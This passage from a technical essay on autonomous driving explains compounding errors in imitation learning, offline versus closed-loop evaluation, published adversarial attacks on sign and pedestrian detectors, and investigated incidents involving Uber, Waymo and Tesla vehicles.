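Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also derived a much smaller upper bound for a policy that performs well in the situations its own actions lead to. The bound depends on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

To derive it, imagine a series of drives in which the learner controls the car for the first t steps and the expert controls it for the rest. Increasing t by one changes who chooses a single action. The learner gets that action wrong with probability εₜ, now measured in situations that the learner has reached, and the mistake adds at most u. Going from a drive controlled entirely by the expert to one controlled entirely by the learner takes T such changes, so:

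J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

If a mistake affects only one step, u is 1 and the bound is 0.06. If the expert needs two seconds of very bad driving to get the car back into its lane, u is 20 and the bound is 1.2. If the mistake puts the car in front of a lorry, even an expert may be unable to prevent a crash, so u can be close to 600 and the bound is back at about 36. The bound is therefore roughly Tε only when the car can recover quickly.

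Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), to achieve a low error rate in the situations the learner reaches when it drives. The expert drives first, and the learner trains on the recordings. The learner then drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The algorithm adds these labeled situations to the earlier data and trains a new policy on all the data. The learner then drives with the new policy, and the labeling and training repeat.

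The guarantee has several conditions:

- The expert must be able to label situations that a good driver would rarely get into.
- Some policy of the chosen type must fit all the collected data with a low error rate, which may be impossible if a frozen encoder has dropped information that the expert uses.
- The training loss must be strongly convex, meaning roughly that it is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. As a function of a deep network's weights, it generally isn't.
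- The number of training rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, even with unlimited data in each round. With a few drives per round, the basic proof requires a number that grows with u²T². The guarantee applies to the best policy from all the rounds, which may not be the last.

In practice, far fewer rounds can be enough. Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track without barriers. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Extra laps by the human expert didn't improve ordinary behaviour cloning because they were nearly all alike and contained few examples of recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after 15.

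In the game Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings contained no examples of getting away from one. DAgger helped much less with reading handwritten words, where it raised the share of correct letters from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent. In that task, a mistake changes the guess about the previous letter, which is part of the next input, but not the image of the next letter. Driving is much more like the games, because a steering error changes the whole camera image.

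Running DAgger on a public road would let a partly trained policy make dangerous mistakes, so developers have good reason to use a simulator. They can also create some of the missing situations artificially, as Toromanoff and colleagues did by moving the camera around their autopilot.

Reinforcement learning also trains on situations that the policy reaches itself, but with rewards instead of expert labels. This removes the mismatch that leads to the T² bound. It doesn't guarantee a bound of Tε, because there is no expert to define ε and the policy may never practise recovering from a rare situation. The earlier limit on how much value an adversary can remove also contains a square, 1/(1 − γ)², where 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter to a discounted return.

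### When longer drives don't need more data

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that behaviour cloning doesn't always need far more data for long tasks than methods like DAgger do. For years, researchers had taken the T² bound as evidence that it does. Foster, Block and Misra studied a common training loss, log(1/p), where p is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action.

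Adding this loss over a drive gives the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability of the expert's whole sequence of actions. For example, a policy that gives each correct action a probability of 0.9999 gives a sequence of 600 correct actions a probability of about 0.94. The loss therefore measures how well the policy matches complete drives. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, Foster and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

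lost reward ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

R is the range of the total reward for a drive, n is the number of recorded drives, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner could choose from. The number of steps doesn't appear in the bound, but it can affect R. R and the bound both grow in proportion to the number of steps if the car can gain or lose reward at every step, but not if the reward depends only on whether the car crashes.

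The new result is consistent with the earlier calculation. A policy with a 6 per cent chance of making a mistake somewhere in the drive can still lose up to 600 steps when it does, or up to 36 per drive on average. The new result concerns how many recorded drives developers need to reduce that 6 per cent chance. Longer drives also contain more examples, and a policy that uses the same weights at every step can learn from all of them.

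Real driving may not meet the conditions of the proof, which assumes that one of the available policies matches the expert exactly. A human driver may react to something that the car's cameras don't capture or its encoder drops, and then no policy that relies on the encoder's output can match the driver. Human drivers also sometimes choose different actions in the same situation. For such experts, Foster and colleagues found that the number of drives needed can again grow with T² when every step carries a reward.

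In tests of the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss relative to the expert, adjusted for task length, didn't grow as the tasks got longer. The paper also says that the practical benefits of interactive methods such as DAgger are probably real, but that existing theory is too coarse to explain them. The result is a good reason to doubt that long drives always make behaviour cloning fail, but it isn't evidence that a cloned driving policy is safe.

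### Errors that grow and errors that shrink

Steering is continuous, so a cloned policy almost never chooses the expert's exact angle. The size of each error and the car's response to it therefore matter. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps when both the expert and the learner use simple policies, even in systems that seem easy to control. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial, as in the T² bound.

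A simplified car in a lane can illustrate the difference. Let eₜ be its distance from the middle of the lane, and suppose that each decision adds a new error of 1 millimetre:

eₜ₊₁ = a × eₜ + 1 mm

The number a combines the car's physics with the policy's response to being off-centre. After 600 steps from the middle of the lane:

- If a = 0.9, the policy removes a tenth of the offset at each step, and the car is 1 centimetre off-centre.
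- If a = 1, the errors simply add up, and the car is 60 centimetres off-centre.
- If a = 1.01, the offset would be about 39 metres. It passes 1.5 metres after 28 seconds, so the car leaves its lane long before the minute is over.

If the expert always drives in the middle of the lane, eₜ is close to zero in every recording. A policy with a = 0.9 and one with a = 1.01 then fit the recordings almost equally well, even though the first is stable and the second leaves the lane. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* finds that behaviour cloning avoids compounding errors if the expert's data are spread widely enough, which in the lane example would mean including drives that start off-centre. If the system may be unstable, no method can rule out exponential growth in the error without further interaction. In other cases, more sophisticated policies can reduce the problem.

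The same feedback can also correct errors. If a gust of wind pushes the car 50 centimetres sideways and a = 0.9, the offset from the gust shrinks to about 6 centimetres within two seconds. A supervised network, by contrast, can't change its prediction for an earlier image. Some perception errors also become easier to correct as the car gets closer. A pedestrian who was too small to detect at 60 metres fills more of the image at 30 metres, although the car then has less room to stop.

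Recovery depends on how long an error lasts. At 50 kilometres per hour and ten frames per second, each consecutive frame in which the system misses a pedestrian delays braking by 1.4 metres, so ten in a row delay it by 14 metres. A benchmark that scores each image separately gives ten consecutive misses the same score as ten scattered ones. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about steering, where random errors may only make the car wobble but a steady error in one direction ends in a crash. In the lane example with a = 1, errors of 1 millimetre in random directions typically add up to about 2.4 centimetres over 600 steps, compared with 60 centimetres for a steady error.

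Feedback doesn't remove a steady error in the observation. If the perception network always places the middle of the lane 50 centimetres too far to the left, a policy with excellent control will keep the car 50 centimetres left of the true middle. The policy observes no offset to correct, so a better policy can't fix the problem without another source of information.

### Adding reward to imitation

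Researchers at Waymo and Google tested whether reward could improve a policy that had learned from human driving. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, which they divided into ten-second segments. Their method, BC-SAC, combines behaviour cloning with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. It trains the policy to increase the sum of two quantities:

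expected return + λ × average log-probability of the human drivers' actions

The reward only penalised getting too close to other objects or the edge of the road, and the policy learned the rest of its driving style by imitating human drivers. It learned from both the reward and imitation in familiar situations, but mostly from the reward in situations that human drivers rarely get into.

The table compares four methods trained on the hardest 10 per cent of segments, as ranked by a separate model that estimated how likely Waymo's own planner was to have a collision or near miss in each. MGAIL is a form of imitation learning that trains in closed loop. A failure is any collision or departure from the road, and route progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver's.

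| Method | What it learns from | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, full test set | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Recorded actions, open loop | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | Human driving, closed loop | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC | Reward alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | Recorded actions and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, BC-SAC failed 38 per cent less often than MGAIL, the better of the two imitation methods, 40 per cent less often than a method trained on reward alone, and 55 per cent less often than ordinary behaviour cloning. MGAIL, which uses no safety reward, also did better than behaviour cloning, so some of the benefit probably comes from training in closed loop. The methods differ in other ways too, so we can't tell precisely how much of the improvement comes from closed-loop training and how much from reward.

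BC-SAC's advantage disappeared on the full test set, where MGAIL failed slightly less often, though the difference was within the variation between training runs. BC-SAC also covered less of the route, and a slower car has fewer chances to hit something within ten seconds. Adding a small reward for progress made the car cover more distance without a large increase in failures, so slower driving probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

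Lu and colleagues also examined 40 failures of each policy. MGAIL clipped objects 16 times, compared with eight for BC-SAC, and left the road eight times, compared with two. But BC-SAC moved wrongly into another lane seven times, which MGAIL never did. In another 15 of BC-SAC's failures, a simulated road user hit the car after the car had departed from the recorded drive. As in the simulator used by Gao and colleagues, the other road users couldn't react, so some of these collisions might not happen on a real street.

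The study's inputs were the recorded outputs of Waymo's perception system, such as the positions of other vehicles and the state of traffic lights, so it doesn't test whether a policy can handle errors from raw images. The recordings contained some real errors, but those errors didn't change when the simulated car took a different path. A cyclist the system missed during the original drive would probably be missing from the simulation too.

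Gao and colleagues (2025) and Shi and colleagues (2026) also found that adding reward to imitation learning improved results in closed-loop tests, although they used different simulators and neither isolated the effect of perception errors. In Shi and colleagues' tests, as in the Waymo study, the benefit was largest in difficult driving situations.

### Why good predictions can go with bad driving

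Testing a policy on recorded drives is cheap and safe, so developers would like its prediction error to indicate how well it drives. Codevilla and colleagues checked whether it does by training 45 imitation models in CARLA and testing them at several stages of training. The models controlled only the steering, while the expert controlled the speed. In an unfamiliar town, among the half of the models with the lowest errors, squared steering error and the share of successful trips had an absolute correlation of only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

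Codevilla and colleagues compared a model trained on five hours of driving with one trained on 25 hours. In the town used for training, the five-hour model had a lower squared error (0.0005 against 0.0007) but completed only 60 per cent of its trips, compared with 76 per cent for the other model. They also compared two models with similar prediction errors. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A brief but large error at a junction barely changes an average over thousands of frames, mostly of straight road.

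The correlation depended heavily on the choice of recordings. It rose to 0.54 when the researchers added disturbances to the expert's driving in the test data, and to 0.77 when they also used images from cameras facing 30 degrees to the left and right. These images resemble the view from a car that has turned away from its route, so they test whether the policy can return to it. Other ways of calculating the error, such as ignoring small differences, raised the correlation to about 0.65 without new recordings. Giving more weight to errors at high speed, or adding up errors over several steps, did not improve it further.

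A policy can also get a low error by exploiting the order of the recorded frames. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a car waiting at a red light. The expert's action is the same in every frame until the light turns green, so a policy that always repeats the previous action makes only one mistake on the recording. If the recording has 600 frames, this policy is right 99.8 per cent of the time without using the camera. In closed loop, it repeats its own decision to stay still and never moves.

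Policies that receive a history of past frames sometimes predict the expert's actions better but drive worse, partly because they can work out the previous action from the frames and copy it. Wen and colleagues reduced the problem by giving more weight in training to moments when the expert's action changed unexpectedly. The problem also affects tests of perception, because a policy that ignores the traffic light can get nearly the same open-loop score as one that detects it.

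*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found that the most promising error measures from 2018 correlated less strongly with driving quality on harder routes. The study tested 82 versions of an imitation model on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. It mainly used CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other violations. The two measures that had correlations of about 0.65 in the earlier study reached only 0.22 and 0.56 with this score. The two studies used different models and mainly different measures of driving quality, so harder routes alone don't explain the decline.

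Aich and colleagues proposed giving more weight to errors on images where the model is uncertain. They ran the model several times on each image with different parts randomly switched off, and used the variation between its predictions as the weight. The correlation was 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier measure, and rose to 0.80 when they estimated uncertainty from several separate models. The formula includes weights that the researchers optimised, so it may work less well on other models. It could also miss the confident mistakes that make perception networks dangerous, because an error gets a low weight when several runs produce the same wrong prediction.

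They also tested the measure on small robotic vehicles. It had the strongest correlations in short tests with traffic lights and crossing toys, but on longer drives across a pedestrian plaza, the ordinary error in steering and speed correlated more strongly with the driving score. Neither test involved a full-sized car, and all the models had learned by imitation, so the results may not apply to policies trained by reward.

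NAVSIM, a 2024 benchmark, is a compromise between replaying recordings and full simulation. A policy plans a path from real sensor data, and NAVSIM simulates the next few seconds to check for collisions and progress. Other road users don't react, and the policy doesn't receive new images from the positions it reaches. NAVSIM can detect a path that leads straight into a parked car, but not a series of small errors that each make the next observation worse. In the CARLA tests by Aich and colleagues, NAVSIM's score correlated less strongly with driving quality than their uncertainty-based measure did.

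Open-loop tests are still useful for finding obvious faults and for checking a perception network on rare objects. But to judge a driving policy, developers need closed-loop tests, in which the sensor data change with the car's position and other road users react. These tests should include starts from bad positions, because a policy that performs well from the middle of the lane may be unable to return to it.

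### Perception, cloning and reinforcement learning compared

A car that combines a supervised detector with a learned policy can have the weaknesses of both.

| | Supervised perception | Behaviour cloning | Deep reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | A correct label for each image or scan | The expert's action in each recorded situation | Rewards for the results of the policy's own actions |
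| Error growth | About Tε mistakes over T separate images | Extra cost of up to T²ε, or exponential growth in some systems with continuous actions | No general formula based on ε; depends on how much later reward a mistake can affect |
| Chance of recovery | The next image is unaffected, but the network can't undo a mistake | Poor if the recordings contain no recoveries | Better in situations the policy has practised, with no guarantee elsewhere |
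| Attacker's options | Alter objects or sensor data; corrupt training labels | Disturb observations at a critical moment; corrupt the recorded drives | Disturb observations at a critical moment; corrupt the training images or rewards |
| Suitable test | Labelled data with rare objects, bad weather and attacks, scored by danger as well as average accuracy | Closed-loop drives, including starts from bad positions | Closed-loop drives in unfamiliar places, with realistic perception errors and several attackers |

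## When a perception error leads to a crash

A car is travelling at 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres per hour, when an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead. Once the detector registers the obstacle, the car immediately brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It needs 15² / (2 × 7), or 16.1 metres, to stop, which leaves a margin of 3.9 metres. The detector processes ten frames a second, so each frame in which it misses the obstacle uses up 1.5 metres of that margin.

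If the detector misses n frames before the car brakes, this formula gives the speed v at which the car reaches the obstacle:

v² = 15² − 2 × 7 × (20 − 1.5n)

If the right-hand side is negative, the car stops in time.

| Frames missed | Distance left for braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 m | Stops with 3.9 m to spare |
| 2 | 17.0 m | Stops with 0.9 m to spare |
| 3 | 15.5 m | Hits the obstacle at 2.8 m/s |
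| 6 | 11.0 m | Hits it at 8.4 m/s |
| 10 | 5.0 m | Hits it at 12.4 m/s |

The number of frames the detector can miss without causing a crash depends heavily on the car's speed. At 10 metres per second, the same detector could miss 12 frames and the car would still stop.

The average miss rate is a poor predictor of whether the car will crash. Suppose an obstacle comes into view at 60 metres, and the detector misses it in the first 27 frames but finds it in every frame from 19.5 metres onwards. The car stops, although the detector missed the obstacle in more than half of the frames. If the obstacle first appears at 20 metres and the detector misses it in only the first three frames, the car hits it, although the miss rate is about 15 per cent.

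### What a tracker remembers

Driving software usually has a tracker between the detector and the planner. The tracker links detections of the same object across frames into a track and predicts where the object will be next, so a known object stays in the planner's list through a few missed frames. The tracker creates a track after H consecutive detections and deletes it after R consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists H and R as 4 and 6 in Baidu's Apollo driving software, 3 and 5 in Autoware.AI, and 4 and 40 in a research tracker.

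These rules delay the response to new objects. If H is 4 and the planner ignores unconfirmed objects, the car in the example starts braking at the fourth frame, 15.5 metres from the obstacle, and hits it at 2.8 metres per second even though the detector missed nothing. If the detector misses only the fourth frame, the count restarts and confirmation comes at the eighth, so the impact speed is 9.6 metres per second. Engineers accept some delay because otherwise the car might brake for every momentary false alarm.

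Once a track exists, the tracker makes an attack harder. With R at 6, an attacker must cause six misses in a row to remove a known object. If the detector has a 10 per cent chance of missing the object in any one frame, independently of the others, the chance that it misses the object in six given consecutive frames is one in a million. If the chance of a miss in each frame is 98 per cent, the chance of six in a row is 89 per cent.

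### From a fooled detector to a missed stop

Most laboratory attacks on detectors measure success frame by frame, which leaves out the tracking and braking that follow detection. Shen and colleagues reviewed attacks on the AI in driving systems in *SoK* (2022) and identified six major gaps in this research. They developed PASS, an open platform for testing attacks on whole driving systems, to address the most critical gap in method.

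Wang and colleagues tested three published attacks on stop-sign detection. They printed the attack patterns on full-size signs, placed the signs at the roadside and filmed them from 4 to 45 metres away. They recorded how often each of four detectors found the sign at each distance, then used those rates in a simulator. The simulated car had a tracker, Apollo's planner and a standard controller, and it approached a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour.

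The attacks succeeded in between 5 and 71 per cent of frames. But none of them made the car cross the stop line at speeds where it stopped reliably for an unaltered sign.

The attacks worked best far from the sign, where the car didn't yet need to brake. At 30 miles per hour, the braking distance is about 15 metres. Under one attack, the YOLOv3 detector still found the sign in 90 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker had the sign in memory before the car had to brake.

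The score of 71 per cent was also misleading because it is an average over nine distance ranges, and YOLOv2, the detector in that test, found almost nothing beyond 20 metres whether or not the sign had a pattern on it. By the same average, the detector missed the unaltered sign 66 per cent of the time, so the pattern added only about 5 percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

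Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's movement. Earlier researchers had trained their patterns on images in which all sizes of sign were equally common. In a simple camera model, a sign of height L at distance D appears with size s = fL/D, where f is the focal length. As a car approaches at constant speed, the sign appears to grow slowly at first and then faster, so the number of frames at size s is proportional to 1/s². Wang and colleagues trained on that distribution and used only the sizes that matter for stopping, from the furthest distance at which the detector normally finds the sign down to the braking distance.

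With both changes, the car ran the stop sign in about 70 per cent of runs on average, compared with 20 and 28 per cent when each change was used alone. Against YOLOv5 at 35 miles per hour, the new attack succeeded in all ten runs because the detector missed the sign in about 98 per cent of frames between 20 and 35 metres. At 25 miles per hour, the attack failed at first because the car needs less distance to stop and the pattern was weak close to the sign. After the researchers refined the pattern, the attack succeeded in one run out of ten. Its frame-by-frame score against YOLOv5 was 62 per cent, lower than the 71 per cent of the earlier attack, which never made the car run the sign.

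The original attacks also failed partly because the car braked hard. From 35 miles per hour, a car needs about 20 metres to stop when braking at 6 metres per second squared, but 36 metres at 3.4. A car that brakes gently therefore has to detect the sign from further away, where the patterns work better. With gentler braking, one of the original attacks made the car run the sign in 20 per cent of trials with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 per cent with Autoware's.

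Pedestrians were less well protected than stop signs. The researchers digitally added an existing T-shirt pattern to real footage, and it led to collisions in an average of 47 per cent of simulated runs. The collision rate was 0 to 20 per cent at 25 miles per hour, depending on the detector, and 60 to 100 per cent at 35. The redesigned pattern raised the average to 82 per cent. Tracking and braking distance therefore don't make all published attacks harmless.

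All these rates come from small samples of ten runs each. An attack that works 26 per cent of the time would fail in all ten runs in about one set out of 20. The simulation also treated each miss as independent, which makes the long streaks of misses that delete a track less likely, so the original attacks may be stronger than they looked.

### Sign recognition in cars on sale

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, a black-box attack using altered speed-limit signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reported a larger set of tests, which applied published attacks to several commercial systems. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but they didn't generalise, and the overall success rate was much lower than expected.

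The researchers suggest that one major reason is "spatial memorization", a common design in which the system remembers a sign that it has already recognised. This can make it harder for an attacker to hide a real sign but easier to make the system register a false one. Suppose that a sign appears in 20 frames, that one recognition is enough to store it, and that the result in each frame is independent of the others. A pattern that hides a real sign in 90 per cent of frames then has only a 12 per cent chance of hiding it in all 20. An attacker who wants the system to register a false sign needs just one success, so a pattern that works in 10 per cent of frames succeeds 88 per cent of the time.

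### Tempe, March 2018

The official records of the following road incidents contain no mention of an attacker. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

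| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
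| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the crash. But each time the software changed her classification, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. The designers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

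Based on the NTSB's figures, the software needed to predict the woman's path correctly by roughly 2.1 seconds before impact for the car to stop in time. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how fast the braking could increase, so stopping would have taken about 42 metres, which the car covered in 2.1 seconds. When the car was 42 metres away, the sensors had been detecting the woman for 3.5 seconds.

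The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres, a purpose similar to that of the tracker's H. The car travelled about 19 metres during the delay. By the end of it, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so the software sounded a warning and planned only a gradual slowdown. Its design did not allow maximum braking just to make an impact less severe.

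Police found that the car could brake at an average of about 9 metres per second squared on that road. The car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the software recognised the emergency, and full braking at that moment might have stopped it in about 21 metres. Because brakes take time to reach full force, the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed than the actual 39 miles per hour.

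The car also had an emergency braking system from its manufacturer, Volvo, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors, and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The NTSB named the human operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Her phone had distracted her, and she looked down for five of the last six seconds before impact. Uber's inadequate safety management was among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that, by its own estimate, the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

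### Floodwater and traffic cones

Waymo's 2026 recalls concern cars with no human driver. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes an empty Waymo car that reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

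The software detected the water, but the filing doesn't say whether it estimated the depth or how likely it considered the road to be impassable. It may have misinterpreted the scene by judging the water to be shallow, or it may have judged the road to be probably impassable and driven on anyway, which would be a planning error. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when flooding was more likely. This reduces dangerous encounters but doesn't correct the decision to drive into the water.

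In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times in April, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. When the cars in a fleet use similar software, one fault can cause the same mistake many times before engineers can respond.

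Waymo says the Phoenix cars didn't recognise the closure signs. It attributes the Bay Area events to "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. Better perception may help if a car doesn't recognise that cones close a lane, but engineers need to change the car's priorities if it recognises the closure and enters the lane anyway to avoid something else. Waymo's update addressed both problems and also made cars slow down when they detect a possible construction zone. The company began returning to freeways on 25 June, and all the affected cars had the update by 29 June.

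The problem recurred in November, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, dates the incident to 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway-patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco.

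California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets. Waymo says the recent construction-zone incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. The incidents happened after the June update, so that fix was evidently incomplete. The public record doesn't show whether recognition or planning failed this time.

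### Stopped school buses

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars often stopped and then drove off too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces this to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The software already had features to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. After the change, it sometimes classified a stopped Waymo car as blocking the school bus and made the car drive on.

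A car could therefore detect the bus correctly and still misjudge how to respond. The filing covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November. There were no collisions, but NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes a letter from the Austin school district about a Waymo car that passed a bus while a student was still in the road.

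Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November, but on 1 December it received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The school district had asked the company to stop operating while students were getting on and off buses, but says Waymo refused.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, in which an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

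The remote worker gave the wrong answer, but Waymo's design determined how the car responded to it. Waymo could, for example, program the car to stay where it is if its cameras still show an extended stop arm. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't specify what the worker could see, how much confidence the software assigned to its reading of the signals, or whether it could have overruled the answer. The incident also helps explain how violations could continue after the recall, because the fix described in the recall filing addresses the mistaken judgment that the car was blocking the bus and would not prevent a wrong answer from a remote worker.

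Another Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Audacy. In November, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

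Violations continued, but the timing of the incidents doesn't show that they became more frequent. Waymo deployed the faulty release widely in mid-September 2025, about two months before it finished installing the fix, and the query came almost a year after the fix. Even a much lower rate of violations could produce more incidents over the longer period. To judge the remedy, investigators need the number of encounters with stopped school buses before and after it. They also need to separate the causes, since incidents like the one on 12 January may require changes to remote assistance as well as to the driving software.

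### Poor visibility and a hidden child

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla is more directly about sensing. In October 2024 the regulator began investigating Tesla's FSD after four reported crashes in reduced visibility, such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The agency is examining whether the software can detect when visibility is too poor and respond appropriately. Opening an investigation does not establish a defect, and because a human driver is supposed to supervise FSD, a failure to intervene could also have contributed.

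According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. She had got out of a car waiting in a queue and crossed the road between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car was approaching in the other lane at 17 miles per hour, and other vehicles blocked the view. It braked before hitting her, and she reported minor injuries.

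School Bus Fleet quoted Waymo as saying that the child "suddenly entered the roadway" from behind an SUV. Immediate detection might not have prevented the collision. At 17 miles per hour, or 7.6 metres per second, the car in the worked example needs 4.1 metres to stop. If a child appears 3 metres ahead, the car hits her at 4 metres per second even if the detector finds her in the first frame. At 10 miles per hour, the car needs only 1.4 metres and stops in time.

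The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't include when the car detected the girl, how far away she was or how fast the car was moving at impact. If it detected her as soon as she was visible, the remaining question is about planning, namely whether 17 miles per hour was slow enough for that street. The speed limit was 25 miles per hour, but a 15-mile-per-hour school zone ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) before the crash site. NHTSA (2026) notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby during the school's normal drop-off hours. A cautious driver might slow down in such a scene before any child is visible.

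### Where each error happened

In a sensing error, the sensors or detector fail to register something that matters. In an interpretation error, the software registers it but misidentifies it or wrongly predicts what it will do. In a planning error, the software has the right information but chooses a bad action. Human error covers mistakes by drivers, test operators and remote workers.

| Case | Most likely type of error | Main unknown |
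|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Interpretation, then planning, with human error by the operator | Whether the revised software would have prevented the crash on a real road |
| Flooded road, 2026 | Planning, possibly interpretation | The software's estimate of how dangerous the water was |
| Construction zones, April and May 2026 | Interpretation in Phoenix; interpretation, planning or both in the Bay Area | Which error caused each Bay Area entry |
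| Freeway incidents, November 2026 | Not established | Why the cars entered a closure after the June update |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Interpretation of what the bus needed, leading to a bad plan | How Waymo trained and tested the changed prediction method |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Human error after the software asked for help | What the worker saw, and whether the software could overrule the answer |
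| Tesla in reduced visibility | Suspected sensing error, possibly with human error | What the cameras and software registered before each crash |
| Santa Monica, 2026 | Not established; possibly planning | When the car detected the child, and its speed at impact |

None of these records shows that reinforcement learning was at fault. Uber's software in Tempe followed explicit rules about object classes, expected paths and braking limits. Waymo trains its driving model partly with rewards, so reward-based training could have contributed to its incidents, but the recall filings don't attribute any of the incidents to that training. The school-bus filing comes closest by naming a changed prediction method, but it doesn't explain how Waymo trained that method.

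### Miles and encounters

These cases don't show how often such errors happen per mile driven. According to NHTSA, Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. At that pace, its cars drove roughly 14 million miles in the seven weeks when they received the 12 school-bus citations, or about 1.2 million miles per citation.

The rate per encounter with a stopped school bus is higher, because most miles don't include one. If the cars met one every 1,000 miles, they were cited in about 0.09 per cent of encounters, and if they met one every 10,000 miles, about 0.9 per cent. These encounter rates are hypothetical, and the real number of violations could be higher because some may not have led to a citation.

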